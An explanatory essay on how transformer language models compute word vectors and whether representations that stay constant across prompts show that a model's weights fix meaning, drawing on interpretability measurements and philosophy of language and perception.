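# Do representations that stay the same across prompts show that a language model's weights fix meaning?

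## What stays fixed in a language model and what changes with the prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, almost all of which share a basic design called the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that the network uses to multiply and shift its inputs. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The prompt changes from one use to the next. It consists of the user's question, any instructions the company running the model has placed before it, and the text the model has produced so far in reply.

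Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, have found internal states that recur in much the same form across prompts. Whether this shows that the weights, and not the prompt, give these states their meanings depends partly on how the networks work and partly on an old philosophical problem about what makes a word, a mark or a brain state mean one thing and not another.

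### The path of one word

Given the prompt "She ordered a cup of coffee", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model's weights include a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. If "coffee" is a single token, the model starts by looking up its row, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the token embedding. This embedding is the same whether the word appears in a recipe or a customs form. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare it to a basic definition that ignores context and supports little more than guesses from common two-word patterns, such as "pie" after "apple". Many models also add a vector for the word's position in the text, which Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, mentions but sets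 aside, since it has little to do with what the word means.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 of them, and its vectors are 4,096 numbers long. Each layer does two jobs. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately, with the same weights at every position. Both add their results to the vector that was already there. Interpretability researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream, a picture they credit to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Apart from some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as

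$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding at the bottom and $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. So "coffee" has one token embedding and then a fresh vector after every layer, each a contextualized embedding, with more of the sentence mixed in.

The mixing is the part worth slowing down for. Attention runs in units called heads, and each head has four matrices of weights, $W^Q$, $W^K$, $W^V$ and $W^O$. In the account that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give in *Speech and Language Processing*, the head multiplies the current vector for "coffee" by $W^Q$ to get a query $q_i$. It multiplies the vector at each position up to and including "coffee" by $W^K$ to get a key $k_j$ and by $W^V$ to get a value $v_j$. Then it compares the query with every key:

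$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(\text{score}_{ij}), \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W^O$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in the query, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. If "cup" gets a share of 0.7, its value vector enters the sum with weight 0.7, and the other positions divide the remaining 0.3. A layer runs several heads side by side (eight in the 2017 design), each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs.

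The weights contain a procedure for computing a score from any two vectors, but they don't contain the figure 0.7. That figure, the share of attention from this "coffee" to this "cup", exists only once both words are in the prompt.

Each position in these models also attends only to itself and to earlier positions. The vector at "coffee" is therefore the same, at every layer, in "He pointed at the coffee table" and "He pointed at the coffee stain", because the sentences differ only after that word. Any joining of "coffee" with "table" has to happen at the position of "table". Jurafsky and Martin make a similar point with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The next words could be "was too tired" or "was too wide", so "it" could refer to the chicken or the road, and its vector may have aspects of both.

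After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns those scores into probabilities, the model draws a token from them, and the process repeats with that token added to the text (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

### Weights and activations

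An activation is a vector that the model computes at one layer and one position while processing a particular prompt. The contextualized embeddings of "coffee" are activations, and so are its queries, keys and values. With $\theta$ for all the weights together and $x_1, \dots, x_t$ for the tokens up to position $t$, the activation at layer $\ell$ is

$$h_{\ell,t} = F_\ell(\theta;\; x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

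where $F_\ell$ is just the sequence of steps described above. Both arguments do work. Train the model further, and the same prompt produces different activations; change the prompt, and the same weights do. A model sitting in a file on a disk has weights and no activations at all. Give it a prompt, and the activations follow with nothing left to chance apart from rounding in the hardware. The randomness of a chatbot's replies comes in later, at the draw of the next token.

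For this reason it makes little sense to divide activations into those that come from the weights and those that come from the prompt. Middle C on a piano sounds the same in every piece because of how someone tuned the string, and it sounds at a given moment because someone pressed the key. The tuning explains why the note stays the same, but it is not itself a sound. In a neural network, according to Beckmann and Queloz, the model's possession of a feature shows up in its activations, while the weights encode the feature by disposing parts of the network to respond to certain inputs. Before any prompt arrives, then, what exists is a large set of facts about what the network would compute for different texts. The token embedding is the limiting case, since the prompt contributes only the presence of the word.

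### Directions in activation space

Vectors of two numbers can be drawn as points on paper, and they follow the same arithmetic as vectors of 4,096 numbers, so this example uses a toy model with two-number vectors. Suppose its token embedding of "coffee" is (3, 0). When "coffee" follows "She ordered a cup of", the layers add (0, 4) to the embedding, which gives (3, 4). When it follows "Her coat was the colour of", they add (1, −3), which gives (4, −3).

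How alike are these vectors? The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It divides the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths because, as Singh (2024) points out in *Natural Language Processing*, the dot product alone is biased by length. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) doubles its dot product with (3, 0) from 9 to 18, but the cosine stays at 0.6 because the direction hasn't changed.

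A direction is a line through the space and can be specified by a vector of length 1, such as (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of an activation with this vector is the activation's projection, which measures how far the activation lies along the line. If, across many texts, the projection tends to be high when the passage concerns something to drink, researchers would call the line a concept direction for drinks. Barez and colleagues describe the stronger hope behind such directions, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that the projection approximately measures how strongly a concept is present, and that adding more of the direction to an activation shifts the model's behaviour accordingly.

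| "coffee" in the toy model | Vector | Cosine with the token embedding | Reading along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (3, 0) | 1 | 1.8 |
| After "She ordered a cup of" | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 5 |
| After "Her coat was the colour of" | (4, −3) | 0.8 | 0 |

The two columns of results conflict. The vector for "coffee" in the coffee-coloured coat prompt has a higher cosine with the original embedding than the vector in the cup of coffee prompt, but its drink reading has dropped to zero. The cosine between the two contextualized vectors is 0, although they belong to the same word. Whether "coffee" keeps the same representation across the two prompts therefore depends on which measurement is used.

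A reading also discards much of the information in an activation vector. The vectors (5, 2.5) and (3, 4) both read 5 along the drink direction, although they are otherwise different. The direction stays the same across prompts because a researcher picks it once and keeps it. But the link between a high reading and talk of drinks may change with the prompt, and so may what later layers do with activations that lie far along that direction.

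Finding directions one concept at a time is slow, and it requires knowing in advance which concepts to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to find many directions at once. It rewrites each activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the form that *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives, apart from the letters, an encoder and a decoder do this in turn:

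$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $f$, and the function $σ$, in the simplest version, replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from that list. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding the activation accurately and for leaving nearly all of $f$ at zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the matching number in $f$ is the amount of that direction in the sum. In the toy model, a dictionary with the directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, −1) could rebuild (3, 4) from five units of (0.6, 0.8) alone, and (4, −3) from four units of (1, 0) and three of (0, −1). Each dictionary entry is called a feature, and is active on some inputs but inactive on most. The name is slightly too strong, since researchers choose the size of the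 dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "latents" instead, because it takes further work to show that the entries match anything the model itself uses.

### Vehicle, content and determinate meaning

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses a second problem with the word "feature". Some researchers use it for a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and others for what that part responds to, such as a curve in a picture or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle, which is the physical or computational state that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the example of a map, where the lines are vehicles and the territory is their content.

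A vehicle and its content can each change without the other. The word spelled g-i-f-t means a present in English and poison in German, while "coffee" and "Kaffee" are different vehicles with the same content. All the numbers in the toy model (the vectors, cosines, readings and entries in $f$) belong to the vehicle, and the label "drink" did not come from the arithmetic.

Machine-learning papers call almost any activation a "representation", whether or not it stands for anything. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, use the neutral term "internal state" for states that may or may not represent something. This term is better when the question is whether a state has any content at all.

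The last notion is determinacy. A message has a determinate meaning if some fact rules out the other readings, even if the reader does not know that fact. Suppose someone finds a note on the kitchen table that reads "Meet me at the bank at six." The friend who wrote it fishes most evenings and has also been trying to get a loan, so the reader cannot tell which bank to go to. The note's meaning is still determinate, because the friend had one of the two in mind. Now suppose a toddler pushes word magnets around on the fridge door and happens to form the same sentence. Taken as a message, the sentence is indeterminate, because there is no fact about whether it concerns a river or a lender for further inquiry to uncover. A determinate meaning does not have to be exact. The friend may have meant the riverside without having a particular spot in mind.

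Internal states can raise the same difficulty. Baker and colleagues describe cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell might represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or texture, and its activity correlates with all three. If correlation were the only relevant fact, nothing would determine which of them the cell represents.

The prompt helps resolve an ordinary ambiguity such as "bank". An earlier mention of a pond changes the activation at "bank", and the model goes on to produce text about water instead of loans. This shows how the prompt selects one activation over another, but not what makes the selected activation stand for riversides, or whether it stands for riversides at all rather than, say, a style of sentence in which certain words tend to follow. Before the pond was mentioned, the weights had already fixed which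 texts would produce that activation and what the later layers would do with it. Does anything in the weights also settle what an internal state means before a prompt arrives?

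## The argument from constancy to meaning

One argument that a language model's weights fix meaning starts from a feature that Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. As Beckmann and Queloz describe it, the feature is active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for text that refers to it in various languages, even under a description such as "the coloured bridge in SF". Turning the feature up made the model bring every conversation round to the bridge. Asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself." The same feature is active for a picture and a sentence, though they have no words in common. One might conclude that the weights already hold a meaning, which different prompts activate.

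Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises:

1. Some internal states recur in the same form across varied prompts.
2. Such a state makes the same contribution to the model's processing each time.
3. A state that is constant in this way has a content, and the same content each time.
4. The constancy rules out rival contents.
5. The constancy is due to the weights, since the prompts differ.

Therefore the weights fix a determinate meaning that does not depend on the prompt.

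This argument is a reconstruction from claims that different authors make for different purposes, and none of them defends all of it. Beckmann and Queloz come closest. They hold that features unify very different inputs and that training shapes a feature by what it does for the model's predictions, which together give something like premises 1 and 2. They also support premise 5 when they write that a direction "holds that meaning because of the way the model parameters settled during training". But to show that a feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, and not for bridges or famous landmarks in general, they point out that it reaches its highest values only when the Golden Gate Bridge is in the input. They don't rely on constancy for this.

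Grindrod, in the paper on polysemy, accepts a version of premise 3 for words. The token embedding serves as a word's standing meaning, the meaning the word brings to every use. Grindrod explicitly assumes that language models interpret sentences and that the contextualized embeddings are their interpretations. Since attention's inputs and outputs are vectors of the same kind, it would be odd to count only the outputs as meanings. If we reject the assumption, the fact that the token embedding never changes gives us no reason to treat it as a meaning.

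Premises 3 and 4 also have a precedent in the philosophy of perception. As you walk around a square table, the image on your retina changes, but you still see a square. Each image could have come from a table of another shape, and the visual system settles on one cause by favouring likely ones. Tyler Burge argued in 2010 that this constancy is both necessary and sufficient for perception to represent the world. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, reply that it is not sufficient. Shivering has the function of indicating a drop in body temperature and, like vision, can go wrong, yet Burge does not count it as a representation. The main difference is that vision indicates something further away, and Adams and Maher see no reason why distance should matter.

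The conclusion is that the weights *fix* meanings, which is a weaker claim than that they have them. It is therefore compatible with Goldstein and Levinstein's view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that if anything in a language model refers to the world, it is the activations. But the conclusion follows only on a strong reading of premise 3, on which constancy gives a state its content and isn't just evidence that it has content. If constancy is only evidence of meaning, showing that the weights produce the constancy does not show that they produce the meaning. For example, a printing firm puts the same letterhead on all of a bank's letters. The letterhead is good evidence that a letter comes from the bank, but the firm doesn't make the letter come from the bank by printing it.

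### Four ways of staying the same

"The same form" in premise 1 could mean several things. A state has vector invariance if it is the same vector, or lies along the same direction, in every prompt. It has trigger invariance if it occurs under the same conditions in every prompt, and effect invariance if it affects later computation in the same way. It has relational invariance if it keeps the same similarities to the model's other representations, so its nearest neighbours stay the same.

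The table describes a hypothetical small model that reads only recipes and customs forms. Each row describes a possible state at one of the model's middle layers. Where an entry has two parts, the recipe comes first and the customs form second.

| What stays the same | Vector | Trigger | Makes likelier | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector only | (1, 0) | a fruit / a sum of money | "peeled" / "due" | "dessert" / "tax" |
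| Trigger only | (1, 0) / (0, 1) | a fruit | "peeled" / "declared" | "dessert" / "cargo" |
| Effect only | (1, 0) / (0, 1) | an oven temperature / a postcode | a full stop | "hot" / "street" |
| Relations only | (1, 0) / (0, 1) | a weight in grams / a number of crates | "of" / "shipped" | "amount" |

Each row keeps one thing constant while the other three change, so no kind of invariance entails any other. The same vector can have different effects in a recipe and a form because later layers also use vectors at other positions, which differ between the two. In the bottom row, the state and the vector for "amount" have both rotated by 90 degrees, so they remain neighbours. The one exception is after the last layer, where only the unembedding matrix is left, so two prompts that give exactly the same vector at the final position must give the same probabilities for the next token.

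In the second row, (1, 0) and (0, 1) count as a single state only because they share a trigger. Anyone who reports that a state recurs has already chosen what counts as the same state, and premise 1 can be true under one choice and false under another.

The choice also affects how the premises fit together, because researchers often identify features by what triggers them, while premise 2 is about their effects. The two can differ widely. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that is strongly active on tokens like "primary" but does not steer the text in any meaningful way when amplified. Under strong amplification, the model just repeats "school", as if it were finishing the phrase "primary school". A catalogue of what features respond to is therefore not yet evidence that they make a constant contribution.

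Some philosophers think that only the relations between vectors matter to meaning. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, defends the view that two vector spaces capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. On this view, a word's vector could move a long way without changing the word's meaning if its neighbours moved with it.

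### Constancy without meaning

A token's embedding is the same in every prompt because the model reads it from what *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) calls a "simple look-up table". The table returns the same row each time the token appears, whatever numbers the row contains. Before training, those numbers are typically random, yet the embedding is just as constant across prompts as it is after training.

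Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, investigated whether the trained rows hold anything about meaning, which is a separate question from whether they stay constant. The rows might have been placeholders, with attention adding everything semantic later. They sorted the 50,265 token embeddings of the model RoBERTa-base into 200 clusters by closeness and read through the clusters. They list 67 as clear examples of words that belong together in meaning, such as family relations, clothing and parts of the body. This is good evidence against the placeholder view, but it comes from how the vectors lie relative to one another. Each vector would have been just as constant if the clusters had grouped unrelated words.

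Other states are constant because they have nothing to do with what the prompt is about. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few very large numbers in the vectors of Meta's LLaMA2-7B. They always appear in the same two places in the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical entry in the vector is around 0.2. Setting four of these numbers to zero lowered the model's average score on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, but replacing them with their averages over many texts left the score at 68.94%.

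So the model needs these numbers, but it still works if they never vary. They act like a constant term in an equation. A quantity with only one possible value carries no information, and carrying information is one of the conditions on representation that Goldstein and Levinstein take from the philosophical literature. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking case in Qwen3-4B. This model has no special token to open a text, so the first position holds whatever word comes first. Yet after one particular layer, the vector at that position has almost the same length and direction across very different inputs. The vectors for an opening "Coffee" and an opening "Parliament" would end up nearly alike because information about the word has been lost.

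A lookup table can be both constant and selective. Suppose a program stores a random six-digit number for every word in the dictionary. "Coffee" gives 482913 every time, and no other word does. Merchants once used such codebooks to save money on telegrams, where 482913 could well have meant coffee because the sender and receiver had agreed on the book. Adams and Maher, following the philosopher John Haugeland, call such meaning derivative because it comes from the agreement. The table would be just as constant without the agreement, so constancy alone does not give the number this meaning.

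Grindrod (2026) gives an example that satisfies even premise 2. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, many strips would be duplicates, and you could recombine them to rebuild many words. A duplicated strip has the same form wherever it occurs and contributes the same ink in the same place. But it has no meaning, and the words that share it may have nothing in common except the shapes of some letters.

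### What a constant state has to show

These cases suggest a condition. Write $s(p, r)$ for the state that a model is in when some property of the prompt has the value $p$ and everything else about the prompt is $r$. A non-trivial invariance requires both of the following:

$$s(p, r) = s(p, r') \ \text{ for all } r, r' \qquad\qquad s(p, r) \neq s(p', r) \ \text{ for some } p, p'$$

The state must stay the same while everything else changes, and it must vary with the property. The massive activations fail the second requirement for any property that concerns what a text is about. The random table meets both requirements if the property is which word someone typed, but it fails if the property is naming a drink, since "coffee" and "espresso" have different numbers. "Everything else" therefore has to include the wording, including wordings that nobody used to pick out the state. Otherwise, a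 longer table that gave the same number to every known name for a drink would also pass.

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, built a score on much the same idea for networks that process images. They count a unit as firing when its activation exceeds a threshold. The global rate $G$ is how often the unit fires on random inputs. The local rate $L$ is how often it still fires when they take the inputs that excite it most and transform them, for example by rotating them. The score is

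$$S = \frac{L}{G}$$

They tried to set each threshold so that $G$ was 0.01, which makes 100 the highest possible score. A unit that is always on has $L = 1$ and $G = 1$, so it scores 1. That is also the score of a unit that fires at random one time in a hundred. Perfect constancy is worth no more than noise unless the unit is also selective. (Among their single-layer networks, the best averaged 32.41.)

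They note that the measure would suit almost any kind of feature. For language, rewordings of a prompt could replace the rotated images. A drink feature that fires on 1% of all texts and on 80% of rewordings that are still about a drink would score 80. But a researcher has to choose the rewordings, and if they all keep the word "cup", a feature for cups will score just as well. More varied rewordings would distinguish these two features, though it is less clear that they could distinguish every pair of rival features.

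Strict equality is an unreasonable requirement for real systems, including people. *Perceptual Constancy* gives the example of a coffee cup that is partly in shadow. We see the cup as one colour, but we also see where the shadow falls, so our response to the two parts can't be entirely the same. A fair version of premise 1 would likewise allow most of an activation to change from prompt to prompt and require only that some part of it, such as its projection onto a direction, track the property. How well words, directions and SAE features track properties in this way is an empirical question.

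Meeting the condition doesn't establish premise 3. Grindrod's strips of paper meet it for the property of having certain marks in a certain column. The condition rules out constancy that could not be a sign of meaning, but it doesn't settle what else a state needs to have meaning.

### One model or many

The argument so far concerns a single model, with the same weights across many prompts. Researchers also compare separately trained models, and some hold that these converge on similar representations, a conjecture known as the Platonic representation hypothesis. Representations can be constant across prompts without being similar across models, and vice versa. One toy model might mark drinks along the direction (0.6, 0.8) in every prompt, while another always marks them along (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to the first. Two models' representations could also match closely on every prompt while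 the vector for "coffee" changes in both from one prompt to the next.

Raw vectors are no use for comparing models, because the axes of one model's space have no fixed relation to another's and the spaces may have different numbers of dimensions. Nearest neighbours can still be compared, which is one attraction of Grindrod's relational view. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different dictionaries, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is part of the research on this problem. This comparison differs from the one between models because the model is the same for both SAEs, so any disagreement comes from the SAEs.

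Agreement between models would matter for premise 5, which attributes the constancy to the weights because the prompts differ. The prompts that activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature differ in wording, but they are all about the same bridge. The weights explain why the model treats them alike, since a copy with random weights presumably would not. But if many separately trained models group the same prompts together, the explanation has to include what those models share, such as similar training text and the world that the text describes. Similarly, gears keep a clock running steadily, but two clocks from different makers may show the same time because their owners set them by the same radio signal.

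## How much of a word's vector survives a change of context

The token embedding of "coffee" never changes, but it is only the starting point. A researcher can measure how much of it lasts by running a model over many sentences that contain the word and comparing the word's vectors at each layer. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports this comparison for three models: ELMo, which uses an older design than the transformer; BERT, a transformer that reads the words on both sides of each word; and GPT-2, an early relative of the models behind ChatGPT. The sentences included one about a dog running along a road and another about a dog with bacon on its back. If the vectors for "dog" were identical in these two sentences, context would have had no effect on them.

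### Two measures and a correction

Suppose a word $w$ occurs in $n$ contexts and has the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ at some layer. Its self-similarity is the average cosine over all pairs:

$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n^2 - n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k \neq j}\cos(v_j, v_k)$$

The second measure, maximum explainable variance, asks how well one fixed vector could stand in for all $n$. Write the vectors as the rows of a matrix, with singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ from largest to smallest. The squares of these numbers give the amounts of the vectors' combined squared length that lie along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The measure is the share that belongs to the best single direction:

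$$\text{MEV}(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

For example, the vectors (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1) each have length 3, and each pair has a dot product of 8, so every cosine is 8/9 and the self-similarity is about 0.89. The squared singular values are 25, 1 and 1, so the MEV is 25/27, or about 0.93. The direction that explains the most variance is (1, 1, 1), which is also the direction of the three vectors' average.

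That looks like a very stable word, but it might not be. In many models the vectors for all words crowd into a narrow cone, so that any two of them have a high cosine. Researchers call this anisotropy. If two words picked at random averaged 0.85 at this layer, our word would hardly be more like itself than like anything else. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average for random pairs:

$$\text{SelfSim}^*(w) = \text{SelfSim}(w) - \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\cos(x, y)\right]$$

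The example drops from 0.89 to 0.04. MEV gets a similar correction, with a random assortment of words as the baseline.

The correction matters a lot in GPT-2, where the average similarity of random pairs was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. After the correction, self-similarity fell towards the higher layers of all three models and was almost zero in GPT-2's last layer. Function words had some of the lowest scores, and the five lowest in ELMo were "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to". A single static vector accounted for less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors, on average, in every layer of every model.

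Function words are a problem for the view that the whole vector is the word's meaning. "The" has few senses, yet its vectors vary more than those of most nouns. Ethayarajh concludes that the variety of a word's contexts drives this variation, not its number of meanings. In a model like GPT-2, a vector should also drift from its word because the top layer has to predict the next one. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that altered a model's vectors at different depths. Changing the vector at an input word had its dominant effect in the early layers, while changing the one at the last position mattered most in roughly the last third. Almost any noun can follow "the", and the text so far determines which ones are likely, so some of the variation in the vectors for "the" comes from predicting the next word.

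### What the 5% figure shows

The last result doesn't show that context supplies 95% of a word's vector, and the arithmetic behind it is puzzling. For vectors of equal length, MEV cannot be lower than their average cosine. Random pairs in GPT-2 averaged about 0.6 in the lower layers, and pairs of the same word were more alike than that, so the uncorrected MEV should be above 60%. But Ethayarajh reports about 30% for GPT-2, and under 5% for ELMo and BERT even before the correction.

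The figures make sense if the software subtracted each word's average vector first, as programs for this kind of analysis normally do. Try it on the three vectors above. Their average is (5/3, 5/3, 5/3), and subtracting it leaves three short arrows, such as (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), spread evenly around a plane. The MEV falls from 93% to 50%. (With three vectors it cannot fall further, but with hundreds it can approach zero.)

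On that reading, the measure first removes the constant part of the word's vector, so the score doesn't show how large that part is. But if a model chose between two fixed senses of a word, the vectors would form two tight clusters, nearly all their variation would lie along the line between them, and the score would be high. Ethayarajh argues from the low scores that the models do not simply assign one of a finite number of senses, and that seems right, at least for a short list of senses.

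The constant part is also useful. When Ethayarajh reduced each word's vectors at BERT's first layer to one, the resulting vectors scored 0.315 on SimLex-999, a test that compares cosines with human ratings of how similar two words are. GloVe and FastText, two sets of static vectors (built as one per word from the start), scored 0.194 and 0.239. In *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models*, Gupta and Jaggi (2021) trained static vectors using BERT's contextualized ones. Their vectors had an average correlation of 0.60 with human ratings over five such tests, against 0.56 for the best static vectors they trained in the usual way. The contextualized vectors must therefore contain stable information about words.

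Giving the model a word by itself would be a simpler way to get at this information, but Gupta and Jaggi note that earlier researchers had tried this with dismal results. *One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) tested seven models that turn a whole text into one vector. When one of them, voyage-3, was given bare words, its similarity scores had a correlation of −0.07 with human ratings on SimLex-999. Putting "Represent the semantic concept:" in front of each word raised the correlation to 0.59. Running text may rarely contain a word by itself, so a bare word is itself an unusual context for models trained on such text.

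### Better measurements

All the self-similarity results are affected by a weakness of cosine: it is a sum with one term for each dimension, so a few large terms can outweigh the rest. The toy vectors for "coffee" after "cup of" and after "the colour of" were (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles. If both vectors are given a third number, 50, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.99, even though the numbers that distinguish the two prompts are the same as before.

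Real models contain numbers like that 50. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, worked out how much each of 768 dimensions contributed to the average cosine between random words. In two late layers of a model called XLNet, one dimension supplied more than 99% of it. When they removed three dimensions from GPT-2's last layer, the cosines between pairs of words changed so much that the new values accounted for only 23% of the variance in the old ones. These "rogue dimensions" reacted strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Setting them to zero in late layers of GPT-2 and XLNet made hardly any difference to the predictions. (That need not hold elsewhere: zeroing four massive activations crippled LLaMA2-7B.)

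The remedy is to standardize each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After that, the later layers agreed with human similarity ratings about as well as the middle layers did. Timkey and van Schijndel also reran Ethayarajh's analyses with and without the rogue dimensions, and found the results extremely sensitive to whether those dimensions were included. So the fall in self-similarity is partly due to a few dimensions that have little to do with words.

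Vectors in newer models are crowded together at least as much, though at different layers. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) covers five model families, including Alibaba's Qwen3. The average cosine between random pairs of vectors passed 0.85 at middle depth in all five and reached 0.99 in some layers of Qwen3. In four of the families it then dropped sharply over the last two layers, where GPT-2's had been highest. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports a different pattern in Llama models, with a jump at the second layer and another rise near the end. Ethayarajh's rule that higher layers are more crowded described the models of 2019 and does not generally hold for newer ones.

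A more direct way to find the constant part is to compare each vector with its own word's average. Let $h$ be the vector of one occurrence, $\bar{h}_w$ the average for its word, and $\bar{h}$ the average over all words. Summing over every occurrence,

$$\sum |h - \bar{h}|^2 = \sum |\bar{h}_w - \bar{h}|^2 + \sum |h - \bar{h}_w|^2$$

The first term on the right comes from the word's identity, and the second from the context. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) uses a finer breakdown for six models, after rescaling the dimensions so that the rogue ones don't dominate. Word identity accounts for 19% to 38% of the variation. A word's grammatical class in the sentence accounts for 1% to 3%, and the combination of word and class for another 2% to 8%. The remaining 56% to 72% is specific to the context.

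These percentages do not contradict the 5%, because they compare the differences between words with the differences within a word, while the MEV describes only how one word's vectors vary. They are more useful for assessing the argument from constancy. Context accounts for most of the variation, but the word itself still accounts for a sizeable share. Some of the variation due to context may not be a change in meaning, since it also includes things like the model's prediction of the next word.

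What produces the constant share? In Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, the answer has two parts: the token embedding and the company that the word usually keeps. They measured the average share of attention, $P_{st}$, that each attention head gives from token $s$ to token $t$ over a large body of text. With $c_t$ for the average vector of token $t$ and $v$ for the head's value step, the head's average addition to $s$ is approximately

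$$\hat{z}_s = \sum_t P_{st}\, v(c_t)$$

They started from the token embeddings and repeated this step layer by layer, applying the model's own MLPs in between. This let them predict the average vectors of the 1,000 most common tokens without running the model on any further text. After centring, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual averages stayed above 0.9 through GPT-2's middle layers and above 0.75 at the end. For Qwen-3-14B and Google's Gemma-2, it was well above 0.75 at most layers, but two Llama models fitted less well. Running each token through the network by itself gave worse predictions at every layer.

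So the average vector for "coffee" halfway through a model's layers already contains typical contributions from words like "cup" and "black". This complicates premise 5, the claim that the constancy is due to the weights. The weights determine how much attention "coffee" gives to "cup" when both are present, but how often they occur together depends on the text. In practice the choice of text seems not to matter much. Adler and colleagues could estimate the attention averages on one collection and predict the vectors in another, and their collections ranged from web pages to books from before 1919. Still, the constant part of a contextualized embedding is an average over uses, and only the token embedding is available before the model is run on any text.

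### The token embedding as a standing meaning

Philosophers of language have long argued over whether words have a meaning that comes before use. Suppose someone has painted a plant's brown leaves green. "The leaves are green" seems true if you say it to a photographer who wants a green background, and false if you say it to a botanist who is identifying the plant. Contextualists hold that what an expression contributes always depends on the occasion in this way. Minimalists such as Emma Borg reply that the sentence keeps a literal meaning whatever speakers use it to convey. Radical contextualists say that a word's stored meaning is the wrong kind of thing to be part of what anyone says, so context must first turn it into something else.

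The most extreme view, eliminativism, denies that words have stored meanings. Agustín Rayo suggests that each word comes with a "grab-bag" of memories, images and facts. Jeffrey Elman's model of comprehension has no mental dictionary. François Recanati discusses a version of eliminativism in which hearers rely only on their memories of how people have used a word.

Grindrod argues that transformers fall between minimalism and radical contextualism. Recanati distinguishes saturation, in which context supplies what words like "I" and "that" need in order to refer, from modulation, in which context alters a word that has no such need, such as "green". Transformers resemble the contextualist picture because attention modulates every token it processes, whether or not the token embedding requires it, and the architecture doesn't limit how far the result can move. But each word also has a stored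 vector with as many entries as the contextualized ones. Grindrod takes this as a reason to reject the complaint that standing meanings are the wrong kind of thing to serve as meanings in context. The word has a standing meaning, although practically every layer modifies it.

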